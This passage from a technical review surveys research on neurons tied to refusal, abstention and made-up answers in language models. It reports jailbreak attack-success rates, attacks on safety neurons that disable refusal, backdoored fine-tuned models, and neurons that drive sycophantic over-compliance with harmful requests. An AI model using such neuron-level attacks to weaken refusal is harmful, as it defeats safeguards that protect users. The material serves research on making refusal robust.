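where $m$ is the number of tests and $\alpha$ is 0.05, and accept the first $k$ neurons. For just 1,000 neurons to pass in Qwen2.5-7B, the thousandth-smallest $p$-value would have to be below about 0.00005. Under standard assumptions, at most 5% of the accepted neurons are false finds on average.

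The main difficulty was that a neuron could pass the test with only a small difference in activation, not that it could pass by chance. Zhao and colleagues report that activations on harmful and benign prompts differ significantly for almost every neuron. When nearly all neurons pass, the procedure is hardly stricter than an ordinary 5% test. With 200 prompts in each set, a $d$ of about 0.2 is then enough to pass. At that value, a random harmful prompt gives a higher activation than a random benign one only 56% of the time.

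These small differences can be real but unrelated to safety. The harmful prompts come from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the benign ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The two sets of prompts may also differ in length, tone and sentence structure, and a neuron that responds to any of these could pass the test.

TripWire therefore adds a filter for general-purpose neurons, using 200 exam questions from MMLU. If $\mu_h$, $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ are a neuron's average activations on harmful prompts, benign prompts and exam questions, its score is

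$$\rho = \frac{\mu_u-\mu_s}{\mu_h-\mu_s}.$$

The method excludes neurons with a score above 0.5. For example, a neuron that averages 0.2 on benign prompts, 1.2 on harmful ones and 0.9 on exam questions has a score of 0.7, so it responds to exam questions much as it does to harmful requests. The method then ranks the rest by AUROC and keeps the top ones.

The filter measures only how a neuron's activation changes, so it doesn't remove neurons that are always active. A neuron that averages 5 on benign prompts, 5 on exam questions and 6 on harmful requests has a score of 0, so it passes and counts as specific to safety even if it fires on every token. A neuron that responds to a topic, such as weapons, could also pass if few of the exam questions mention that topic.

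### Detecting harm and deciding to refuse

A neuron that responds to harmful content does not necessarily help the model refuse. A neuron for explosives might fire on a question about the history of mining, which the model would answer. A neuron involved in the decision to refuse should fire when the model wrongly refuses a harmless question, such as how to kill a Python program.

Zhao and colleagues conjecture that safety neurons both detect harmful input and trigger refusal, but they don't sort the neurons into these two groups. To test whether activating the selected neurons makes the model refuse, they calculate each neuron's average activation on harmful prompts and hold the neuron at that value while the model writes its answer.

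The table shows what happened when they did this for every request, harmful or not. The attacks were prompts written to get around refusals, and the quality score is from MT-Bench, a test of answers to ordinary questions:

| Model | Neurons held | Successful attacks | Harmless questions refused | Answer quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 43.0% | 0% | 4.94 |
| | about 1,000 | 6.3% | 2.0% | 4.70 |
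| | about 2,500 | 0.8% | 15.0% | 4.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 33.1% | 0% | 6.60 |
| | 1,000 | 1.1% | 8.8% | 5.22 |
| | 2,500 | 0.3% | 31.3% | 4.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 24.1% | 0% | 7.40 |
| | 1,000 | 5.3% | 8.0% | 7.02 |
| | about 2,500 | 1.7% | 12.5% | 5.87 |

Activating these neurons promotes refusal, so they do more than correlate with it. But with them activated, all three models still answered most harmless questions, which suggests that refusal also depends on signals from outside the selected set. The experiment can't distinguish between the two proposed roles, because activating a neuron that only detects harm could still cause a refusal through later neurons.

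In normal use, TripWire avoids most of the unwanted refusals by first running a classifier on the selected neurons' activations. It holds the neurons at their harmful-prompt averages only if the classifier labels the request malicious. With 2,500 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the share of harmless questions refused from 31.3% to 3.1%, while 0.5% of attacks succeeded.

The researchers also compared TripWire with a probe, a simple classifier that uses all the activations in a layer to predict whether a prompt is harmful. Neurons with large weights count as safety neurons. But when there are far more neurons than prompts, many sets of weights fit the data equally well. For example, if two neurons always had the same activation, the classifier could give all the weight to either one.

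In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe selected 10,811 neurons. Holding them all at their average activations on harmful prompts made the model refuse half of the harmless questions. This supports the claim that probes select many general-purpose neurons, but the size of the probe's set, more than four times that of TripWire's, may also explain the result. In Llama-2-7B, where the sets were closer in size, the probe's neurons caused fewer unwanted refusals than TripWire's 2,500.

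Li and colleagues tried to isolate the decision to refuse by comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. They discarded harmful prompts that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. The two remaining groups still differ in topic as well as in the model's decision. The discarded prompts would have been more informative, because they separate topic from decision.

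To address part of this problem, they next measured each candidate neuron's effect on the probability that the model would begin a refusal, and compared it with the effects of 300 control neurons. After correction for multiple tests, between 48 and 130 neurons per model remained. This test should exclude neurons that respond to a dangerous topic but don't affect the response.

However, the test measured only the first token of 17 stock refusals, such as "I cannot". A neuron could pass by making that wording more likely without affecting whether the model refuses. To check for this, Li and colleagues divided the change in actual refusals, as judged by GPT-4o, by the change in stock phrases. The ratio ranged from 0.09 to 1.88 across models. At 0.09, a 100-percentage-point fall in stock phrases would correspond to a 9-point fall in refusals. In such a model, the selected neurons mainly affect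 how a refusal is worded, which is closer to fluency than to a specialised safety behaviour.

The same search found far fewer neurons for harmful images, at most nine in any model when the images were paired with a neutral question. It found none in Gemma-4-31B, although the model refused more than 90% of these requests. Yet the neurons selected with text prompts also influenced refusals of harmful images in nearly all models, including Gemma. Testing neurons one at a time can evidently miss neurons that affect refusals as a group.

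### Training models to refuse without the selected neurons

Another way to test whether selected neurons matter is to switch them off during safety training. If refusal depends on them, training should have to build the behaviour elsewhere. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) uses this idea to make refusal harder to disable. Its method, ABS-Align, gradually switches off the selected neurons while the model learns to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones, and switches them back on at the end.

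In Gemma-2-2B, they compared this with the same training when random neurons or none were switched off. They then attacked each trained model's safety neurons and scored its responses to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a specific and convincing one:

| Training | Harmfulness score after the attack |
|---|---|
| No extra safety training | 0.71 |
| Safety training with all neurons on | 0.52 |
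| Safety training with random neurons switched off | 0.50 |
| Safety training with selected neurons switched off | 0.23 |

The extra training alone lowered the score by 0.19, and switching off random neurons made almost no further difference. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the score by 0.27 more than switching off random ones did. This is good evidence that the selected neurons are more involved in refusal than random ones, at least in this model.

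This is weaker evidence that the neurons specialise in refusal, because the ranking method favours neurons whose activations vary a lot for any reason. The method uses pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar content and structure, which reduces the influence of irrelevant differences. But it ranks each neuron by the absolute difference in its activation within a pair, averaged over all pairs, without dividing by the neuron's usual variation.

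Suppose one neuron does not respond to harmfulness but has a standard deviation of 2, and another has a standard deviation of 0.1 but is always 1 higher on harmful prompts. If the first neuron's values within a pair were independent and normally distributed, its average absolute difference would be about 2.3, compared with about 1 for the second. Closely matched prompts would narrow this gap but might not remove it. A better control would be to switch off random neurons that vary as much as the selected ones.

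Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that selection methods can miss safety neurons and include unrelated ones. They also note that some neurons have several functions, which makes it hard to assign them to safety alone.

*Mask2Shield*, by Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), describes a similar method that adds a separate safeguard for answers to harmless requests. Each training step uses one harmful and one harmless request. The method sets the selected neurons to zero for the harmful request and trains the model to refuse without them. It leaves all neurons on for the harmless request and trains the model to match the answers of a frozen copy of the original model. Without this second part, the model could learn to refuse everything.

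The loss for each pair is a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal L = \lambda_1\,\mathcal L_{\text{refusal}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal L_{\text{ordinary answers}},$$

where the first term is high if the model gives the refusal a low probability, and the second is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions.

The researchers trained ten models with about 600 pairs of requests. They then selected safety neurons again in each trained model, because the training might have protected only the original neurons and left a new weak point. Attacks on the selected neurons succeeded on 80 to 279 of 313 harmful prompts before training, depending on the model, and on 1 to 44 afterwards.

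Both studies suggest that refusal need not depend on a small set of neurons that current methods can find. Training therefore at least partly determines whether a model depends on such a set, so tests of the two-group hypothesis that use refusal neurons may give different results in differently trained versions of the same model.

### Redundancy across neurons and layers

Refusal seems to be partly redundant even without this extra training. Li and colleagues searched each model in three rounds, discounting the neurons they had already found. They found only 38–78% of the total in the first round. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in the three rounds. They interpret the later ones as backups that matter only when the main neurons are inactive.

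The first round may have missed some of these neurons. The researchers tested only a limited number of top-ranked candidates and drew new control neurons in each round, so a neuron near the cutoff could fail once and pass later. The number of true backups may therefore be lower than the counts.

The layers also show evidence of redundancy, since no single layer seems to be essential to refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts affects refusal most strongly in layer 12 of 32, but changing the refusal signal in every layer except layer 12 has about the same effect as changing it in all of them.

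This evidence is weaker than it looks because the residual stream carries layer 12's contribution into later layers, so a change in layer 13 can undo much of what layer 12 added, even if the refusal signal came mainly from layer 12. The result also concerns directions in the residual stream, which many neurons can contribute to, rather than individual neurons.

Safety neurons appear in many layers, but TripWire's selected neurons are nearly absent from the early ones. They are most common in layers 12–16 in the two Llama models and in layers 15–21 in Qwen2.5-7B. Yona and colleagues found their entity cells almost entirely in the first six of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers. Refusal and the recall of names seem to rely mostly on different layers in this model, so the neurons for both can't belong to a single layer's rarely firing group. The fourth part of the hypothesis could still be true if each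 layer had its own rarely firing group.

Redundancy also makes the third part of the hypothesis harder to test, because other neurons can compensate for the loss of one, as in the "an" group. Ablating a larger group could overcome this but would be more likely to disrupt unrelated abilities.

### Neurons as detectors of harmful text

A neuron can be a useful detector of harmful text even if it plays no part in refusal. Shone and Dunlap tested this in models with public weights, without training a classifier. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate them most strongly, automated descriptions of those passages, and the tokens the neurons promote.

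The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This shows that some neurons carry readable information about harm. The trained classifiers may have done better because the information is spread over more neurons than the method selected, or because the descriptions used to choose the neurons were incomplete.

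*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) instead uses labelled examples to choose the neurons. Its method, SIREN, trains a classifier on each layer, favouring solutions with few nonzero weights. It then ranks the neurons by the size of their weights and keeps the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total. If four neurons had 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the total weight and the threshold were 75%, SIREN would keep the first two. A second classifier combines the selected neurons from all layers into a harmfulness score.

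SIREN leaves the language model unchanged, so it can detect harmful text whether or not the neurons it selects affect refusal. These "neurons" are entries of each layer's hidden state rather than MLP neurons, so their firing rates would not directly test the two-group hypothesis.

Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons in several fine-tuned models with those in the original models and found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had. They studied behaviours such as hidden backdoors, not refusal. If safety training works the same way, a neuron involved in refusal may originally have had another function, such as recognising descriptions of violence. It would still fire on such descriptions in novels and news reports, and its firing rate would depend partly on how common they are.

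### Why a low firing rate may reflect the corpus

Suppose that 0.1% of a corpus is harmful, and that a neuron fires on 90% of harmful tokens and 1% of all others. Its overall firing rate is

$$0.001 \times 0.90 + 0.999 \times 0.01 \approx 1.1\%.$$

The neuron would count as rarely firing by most standards, but mainly because the corpus contains so little harmful text. The same neuron would have very different firing rates in other corpora:

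| Harmful share of the corpus | Overall firing rate | Share of firings on harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 8% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 99% |

The last row corresponds to a typical contrastive experiment with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The neuron would fire on almost half of that data but on only about one token in 90 in the first corpus, although it responds to harmful text the same way in both.

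A low firing rate is also weak evidence that a neuron detects harm. In the first corpus, a neuron that fired on a random 1% of tokens would have almost the same rate as the harm detector.

How often a neuron appears to fire also depends on where researchers record its activations. A neuron might fire only at the end of a request, just before the model starts its answer. If it fired once in every 50-token harmful request, it would be active on only 2% of the tokens in those requests. On Wikipedia articles, which contain no requests to a chatbot, it might never fire and would then count as dead.

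No known study of refusal neurons reports how often they fire on ordinary text. TripWire comes closest, because it records activations on benign instructions and exam questions, but only at the last token of each prompt. The claim that refusal neurons belong to a group that rarely fires is therefore untested. A fair test would need a corpus that includes ordinary conversations as well as articles.

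## Neurons involved in admitting ignorance or making things up

Under the two-group hypothesis, abstention, like refusal, is a specific behaviour that rarely firing neurons handle. Such a neuron would be inactive in ordinary conversation and fire when the model could not answer a question. Research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, suggests instead that the signal to abstain is on unless something switches it off.

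### Abstention as a default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked a language model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The reply was an apology that it could find no record of such a person. To find the cause, the researchers trained a transcoder with 30 million features and traced which features contributed to the first word of the apology.

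The main contributors were a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant questions a premise or says it lacks information. Part of their input came from features that respond to almost any exchange between a user and the assistant, so the researchers infer that the "can't answer" features are on by default in such exchanges. Features for unfamiliar names activated them further.

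When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball". Artificially activating these features in the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport, such as chess. Suppressing the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model produce words such as "Hypothetical" instead of an answer.

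The same mechanism may explain some made-up answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model abstain. Karpathy's name had apparently switched off its default of abstaining, even though the model could not retrieve a paper he wrote.

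Some tests did not fit this account. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model abstain in the Jordan prompt, and most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, describes abstention more simply as the model's default. But the evidence comes from a handful of prompts, and with the tracing method the researchers found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

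The default also seems to be specific to the assistant role. When given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the same model continued with "Pickleball".

### Known and unknown entities in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and searched for features as follows:

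1. Collect basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, and ask the model to complete facts about each one.
2. Label an entity "known" if the model gets at least two facts right and "unknown" if it gets them all wrong, and discard the rest.
3. Record which features are active at the last token of each name.
4. For each feature $j$ and entity type $t$, calculate how much more often the feature is active on unknown entities than on known ones:

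$$s_{j,t} = f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}.$$

A feature's overall score is its lowest score across the four entity types. A feature active on 80% of unknown players and 10% of known ones would score 0.7 for players, but if it scored 0.3 for cities, its overall score would be at most 0.3. Subtracting the unknown rate from the known rate instead finds features for known entities. The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers. The top unknown-entity feature fires on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and on the invented film "20 Angry Men".

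The search used the base model, which had not been trained as a chatbot. The causal tests used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature's direction to the residual stream made the model abstain on nearly all of them, while adding the known-entity direction made it abstain slightly less often. For comparison, the researchers added ten random features at the same strength.

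They also altered every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction, and the model abstained much less often. This is better evidence of the feature's normal role than the first test, in which the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream. The results were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The feature also affects recall. Some attention heads in later layers retrieve facts from the position of the entity's name, and they attend to that position more when the entity is known. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for known entities, so the feature may block access to a fact as well as prompt the model to abstain.

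### What a default implies for firing rates

If a model abstains by default, it doesn't need a neuron that detects ignorance. It abstains unless a specific signal, one that indicates a familiar name, suppresses the default. This fits poorly with the idea of an abstention neuron that activates only on a rare kind of question.

But a unit that is on by default can have a low measured firing rate. If 95% of users' questions concerned familiar subjects and fully suppressed the "can't answer" features, those features would be active on only 5% of questions, and perhaps almost never on Wikipedia articles. A low firing rate therefore doesn't show whether a neuron detects ignorance or is on by default and usually suppressed. The default-on neurons in GPT-2 Small are different, since they fire on most tokens of ordinary text.

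The Gemma results can't settle the question either. Ferrando and colleagues excluded every feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens from a large text corpus, so the features they studied were bound to fire rarely.

These are also learned features, not neurons. Those in Gemma 2 are directions in the residual stream, to which many neurons can contribute. The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are closer to neurons because they stand in for the MLP blocks, but they may not match individual neurons. A "can't answer" feature could be the sum of small contributions from neurons that fire often for other reasons. To draw conclusions about neurons, researchers would have to find the ones that produce the feature and measure how often they fire. The entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B could be one source of a known-entity signal, but it is unknown whether suppressing such a cell would make a chat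 model abstain.

### When a model detects an unanswerable question but answers anyway

In other models, answering looks more like the default. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the logits for the first token of the response,

$$\Delta = \max_{t\in\mathcal C} z_t - \max_{t\in\mathcal A} z_t,$$

where $\mathcal A$ contains tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure", and $\mathcal C$ contains all other tokens. A positive $\Delta$ means that the model prefers to answer. Its sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

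On average, $\Delta$ was lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. Yet $\Delta$ was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The researchers then added up the contributions of successive layers to $\Delta$. Until about 80% of the way through the model, the total moved towards answering, even when the model eventually abstained. Later layers moved it towards abstaining, but often not by enough to reverse it.

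This could be compatible with the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, despite the apparent contradiction. Nguyen and colleagues counted only each component's direct effect on the final logits, so if an early "can't answer" signal worked through later layers, they would have attributed its effect to those layers. The early push towards answering may also be partly a push towards fluent text, because any component that favoured an ordinary opening word such as "The" would raise $\Delta$.

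This study examines attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so its results don't identify which neurons matter. They do show that the models made poor use of the information they had. A small classifier trained on the contributions of selected components had 81.4% accuracy in deciding whether to answer, 12.2 percentage points higher than using the sign of $\Delta$.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap between detecting an unanswerable question and abstaining is much wider. By layer 15, a linear probe on the residual stream could separate answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (the average of its accuracy on each kind). The model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and about 27% of the answerable ones, so its abstentions had almost no relation to what the probe could detect. On average, the unanswerable questions it answered even looked slightly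 more unanswerable to the probe than those on which it abstained.

These figures probably overstate the model's failure. The answerable questions came from existing quizzes and the unanswerable ones from a separate source, so the probe may have relied partly on differences in style. Some of the unanswerable questions were subjective or hypothetical, and it can be reasonable to answer those with an opinion. Even so, the neurons that indicate whether a question has an answer may not be the ones that make the model abstain, just as detecting harm differs from deciding to refuse.

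### H-Neurons

The best-known neuron-level study, *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), concerns made-up answers rather than abstention. The researchers looked for MLP neurons whose activity predicts that a model's answer is false. They collected ten answers to each trivia question, then kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without admitting ignorance.

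For every neuron, they measured its share of the layer's output, a single-neuron version of CETT. They averaged this share separately over the tokens that state the answer and over the rest of the response. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the answer tokens of false responses from everything else. Because other tokens served as negative examples, a neuron that was equally active throughout a response helped the classifier little.

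The training objective includes an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values:

$$\mathcal L = -\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i) + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|.$$

Here $x_i$ holds the neurons' contributions in example $i$, $y_i$ is its label and $\theta_j$ is the weight of neuron $j$. The penalty drives most weights to exactly zero. Neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons, and they made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in all six models. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with that of one trained on the same number of random neurons:

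| Model | H-Neurons per million neurons | Trivia, random neurons | Trivia, H-Neurons | Invented entities, random neurons | Invented entities, H-Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 350 | 61.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 91.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 10 | 61.1% | 81.0% | 57.4% | 86.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100 | 62.0% | 76.9% | 56.9% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 180 | 65.2% | 83.6% | 58.2% | 95.9% |
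| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 56.1% | 70.1% | 50.6% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 | 68.4% | 82.7% | 69.6% | 96.7% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the H-Neurons did worse than random neurons on questions about invented entities, but in the other five models they transferred well to these questions.

The researchers chose H-Neurons by contrasting true answers with false ones, not by firing rate, so H-Neurons, like safety neurons, could still fire on every token. The researchers did not contrast answers with abstentions. Questions that a model always gets wrong probably involve more obscure names, so some H-Neurons may respond to those names rather than reflect a tendency to guess.

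To find out what the neurons do, the researchers multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3. They tested four behaviors they call over-compliance: accepting a false premise, following misleading information in the prompt, abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, and obeying a harmful request. Amplifying the neurons generally increased all four behaviors, and suppressing the neurons reduced them. The trend was not always smooth. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, the tendency to give in to objections rose and then fell as the factor increased.

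Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons promote compliance in general, and that made-up answers are one result. If so, the same small group of neurons affects both abstention and refusal, as the fourth part of the two-group claim would suggest, but it makes both less likely.

They trace the neurons to pretraining for two reasons. First, the classifiers still predicted false answers better than chance when applied to the base models underlying the chat versions. Second, later training changed the weights of most H-Neurons less than those of other neurons. On a scale from 0 for the most changed neuron in the model to 1 for the least, H-Neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models.

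A typical neuron would average 0.5 on this scale, so the second result is striking only in Mistral-Small. The first result shows that the neurons were linked with false answers before chat training, but not that they affected compliance then, because the scaling experiments used the chat models.

### Stand-ins for larger groups

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B. They used trivia questions (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions people had typed into a search engine (NQ-Open). The neurons again predicted false answers, though only weakly for NQ-Open. The researchers then checked whether the choice of neurons was stable. These are the results for Gemma 3 4B:

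| Question set | Neurons chosen | Strongly correlated with an unchosen neuron | Average overlap between resampled fits | Also top-ranked under an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Strong correlation here means above 0.7 in absolute value. The overlap between two fits is the number of neurons they share divided by the number that appear in either. An overlap of 0.47 means that refitting the classifier on resampled data replaced many of the neurons.

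TriviaQA shared four chosen neurons with BioASQ and one with NQ-Open, far more than chance would produce, while BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. A classifier trained on NQ-Open still predicted false answers on BioASQ with an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance, so different neurons evidently carry much of the same information.

The L1 penalty explains why the chosen neurons vary so much. As with the probes for safety neurons, a classifier can split a total weight of 1 between two identical neurons, A and B, in any way without changing its predictions or the L1 penalty. Now suppose B's contributions are 1% larger. A weight of 0.99 on B has the same effect as a weight of 1 on A, with a smaller penalty, so the classifier gives B all the weight. In another sample, A's contributions might be slightly larger, and the classifier would choose A instead.

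An L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, favours spreading weight across similar neurons. For two identical neurons with a total weight of 1, the penalty is 1 if one has all the weight and 0.5 if they split it equally. Ten nearly identical neurons would each get a weight of about 0.1, so all of them might rank below a less informative neuron with no near-copies. This can explain why the two penalties lead to such different neurons, and also means that the L2 ranking is no better as a list of the neurons responsible.

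The L1 penalty can introduce another bias, because a neuron whose contribution varies more needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the prediction. Unless researchers rescale the contributions first, the classifier will tend to select neurons whose contributions vary widely over equally informative ones whose contributions vary less. This bias would affect any comparison of firing rates between H-Neurons and other neurons.

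Cavus and colleagues also confirmed that the neurons have a small causal effect as a group. Suppressing the nine TriviaQA neurons from their main run lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, about 1 percentage point below the 48.2% that resulted from suppressing random neurons in the same layers. In MedGemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7%, while suppressing random neurons raised it to 50.4%. The significance tests compared suppression with the unmodified model, not with the random control.

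The direction of the effect is also ambiguous, because suppressing these neurons reduced the number of correct answers. If the neurons caused false answers, suppressing them should ideally have turned those answers into abstentions and left correct answers alone. The scoring counted abstentions as wrong, so the model may have abstained on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Alternatively, the intervention may have slightly damaged the model's general ability, which the researchers acknowledge they did not test.

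The firing rates of the chosen neurons would not be enough to test the two-group hypothesis, because another neuron in the same correlated cluster could fire at a different rate and predict false answers almost as well. A test would have to measure the whole cluster.

### How much abstention and refusal have in common

The fourth part of the two-group claim is that abstention and refusal belong to the same group of neurons. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compares the two behaviours in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, using directions in the residual stream. It covers three reasons for declining to answer: an ambiguous question, a lack of knowledge, and a harmful request.

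For each reason, they wrote 64 pairs of prompts that shared a template. One pair might ask who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote a novel that doesn't exist. They averaged the differences in activations within the pairs to get a direction. Adding it in the middle layers made the model decline more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Directions from unmatched sets of prompts had weaker effects, which supports the concern that contrastive selection can pick up differences in topic or style.

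At the layers where they worked best, the directions for missing knowledge and harm had a cosine similarity of 0.19, compared with 0.16 for missing knowledge and ambiguity and 0.09 for ambiguity and harm. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is probably real. But it is small. Even at a similarity of 0.19, only about 4% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

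The overlap still affected behaviour. When the researchers subtracted the harm direction, the model stopped expressing doubt about a fictional film character and invented an actress who had played her. Subtracting the ambiguity direction, by contrast, hardly changed the model's refusal of harmful requests, though it did make the model less likely to abstain when it lacked knowledge.

One neuron could contribute strongly to both abstention and refusal even if the directions for the two are nearly separate. If those directions have a cosine similarity of 0.19, a neuron whose output vector lay midway between them would have a similarity of 0.77 with each.

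According to Itai and colleagues, *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) used linear probes to find a very small number of neurons that indicate whether a question is ambiguous, and changing their activations made models abstain instead of answering directly. The same checks would be needed to determine whether only those neurons carry the signal or whether they stand in for a larger correlated group, as the H-Neurons do.

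## Which abilities fail when neurons are pruned

Pruning a model means permanently removing some of its parts, usually to make it smaller and faster. Under the two-group hypothesis, quiet neurons handle specific behaviours, so pruning the least active ones should leave a model's text fluent but cause refusal, abstention and the recall of rare facts to fail.

Pruning neurons is a stricter test than zeroing the weakest activations on each token, which keeps a rarely firing neuron active on the few tokens where it fires strongly. Experiments so far mostly contradict the prediction, but few of them rank neurons by firing rate or a similar measure.

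### How pruning scores rank neurons

Most pruning methods score each neuron and remove the lowest-scoring ones. Activation-based scores measure how active a neuron is on a sample of text, called the calibration text. Weight-based scores, such as the average size of a neuron's weights, don't require any text. Attribution-based scores estimate how much a neuron affects the model's predictions, for example with integrated gradients, the method used to identify knowledge neurons.

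The calibration text largely determines which neurons look idle. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used this to remove programming ability from several models, including OPT, while sparing other abilities. Their score compares a neuron's importance $I$, usually its mean absolute activation, on text to forget and text to retain:

$$\text{score} = \frac{I_{\text{forget}}}{I_{\text{retain}} + \epsilon}.$$

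The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Here the neurons with the highest scores are pruned first. A neuron with an average of 0.3 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 3, so it would be pruned early. If the aim were to keep code and forget everything else, the same neuron would score about 0.33 and be pruned much later.

In the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, pruning that reduced accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. Some neurons therefore matter more for code than for other text, but like safety neurons, they do not necessarily fire rarely.

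### Width pruning in Llama-3.2

Width pruning removes neurons from each MLP block and leaves the number of layers unchanged. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, applied it to the base versions of two small Meta models, Llama-3.2-1B and 3B. The score adds up the ranges of a neuron's gate and up weights:

$$s_i = \Big(\max_j W^{\text{gate}}_{ij} + \big|\min_j W^{\text{gate}}_{ij}\big|\Big) + \Big(\max_j W^{\text{up}}_{ij} + \big|\min_j W^{\text{up}}_{ij}\big|\Big).$$

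Martra removed between 10% and 60% of the neurons, lowest scores first. The table shows the two versions that Martra considers the best balance:

| Test | 1B, intact | 1B, 40% removed | 3B, intact | 3B, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 31.1% | 26.9% | 56.1% | 43.3% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.6% | 2.1% | 26.8% | 14.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 10.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% | 13.1% |
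| Multi-step reasoning (MUSR) | 34.0% | 42.9% | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 11.6 | 56.3 | 9.3 | 11.9 |

Knowledge fell while instruction-following improved. Perplexity in the 1B model rose nearly fivefold, so pruning harmed general text prediction as well as specialised abilities. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so the pruned 1B model had also lost most of the little knowledge that the test could detect.

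The gains in instruction-following start from very low scores. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas, and damaged text may satisfy some of them by accident. Removing 40% of the neurons from the version of the 1B model that Meta had trained to follow instructions lowered its IFEval score from 36.4% to 14.6%, about the same as the pruned base model's score. The model lost most of the benefit of that training and most of its mathematical ability.

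Martra also found that scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA-MC2, a test built around common misconceptions, moved in opposite directions. The correlation between the two scores was −0.864 across the intact 3B model and its six pruned versions. For the 1B model, the correlation was −0.676, which was not statistically significant.

Martra attributes this to the scoring method, not to a gain in truthfulness. MC2 is the share of probability a model assigns to true answers. Suppose a question has two true and two false options, and the intact model puts 80% of the probability on the false ones, so it scores 0.2. If pruning spread the probability evenly across all four options, the score would rise to 0.5 even though the model had lost information. The 1B model's score on a stricter version of the test, which checks only whether the correct answer ranks first, hardly changed even with 60% of the neurons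 removed.

The study does not test the two-group hypothesis, because it scores neurons by their weights, and a neuron with large weights can still fire rarely. Its results also depend heavily on the choice of score. When the study's score was used to choose which 10% of the 1B model's neurons to remove, perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 5.4 to 17.9. With three other weight-based scores, it rose to between 407 and 1,523.

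### Refusal in pruned models

Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, tried to prune models without weakening refusal. They built on probe pruning, which decides what to remove while the model is in use. Their version works in four steps:

1. Run a small part of the input through a few layers.
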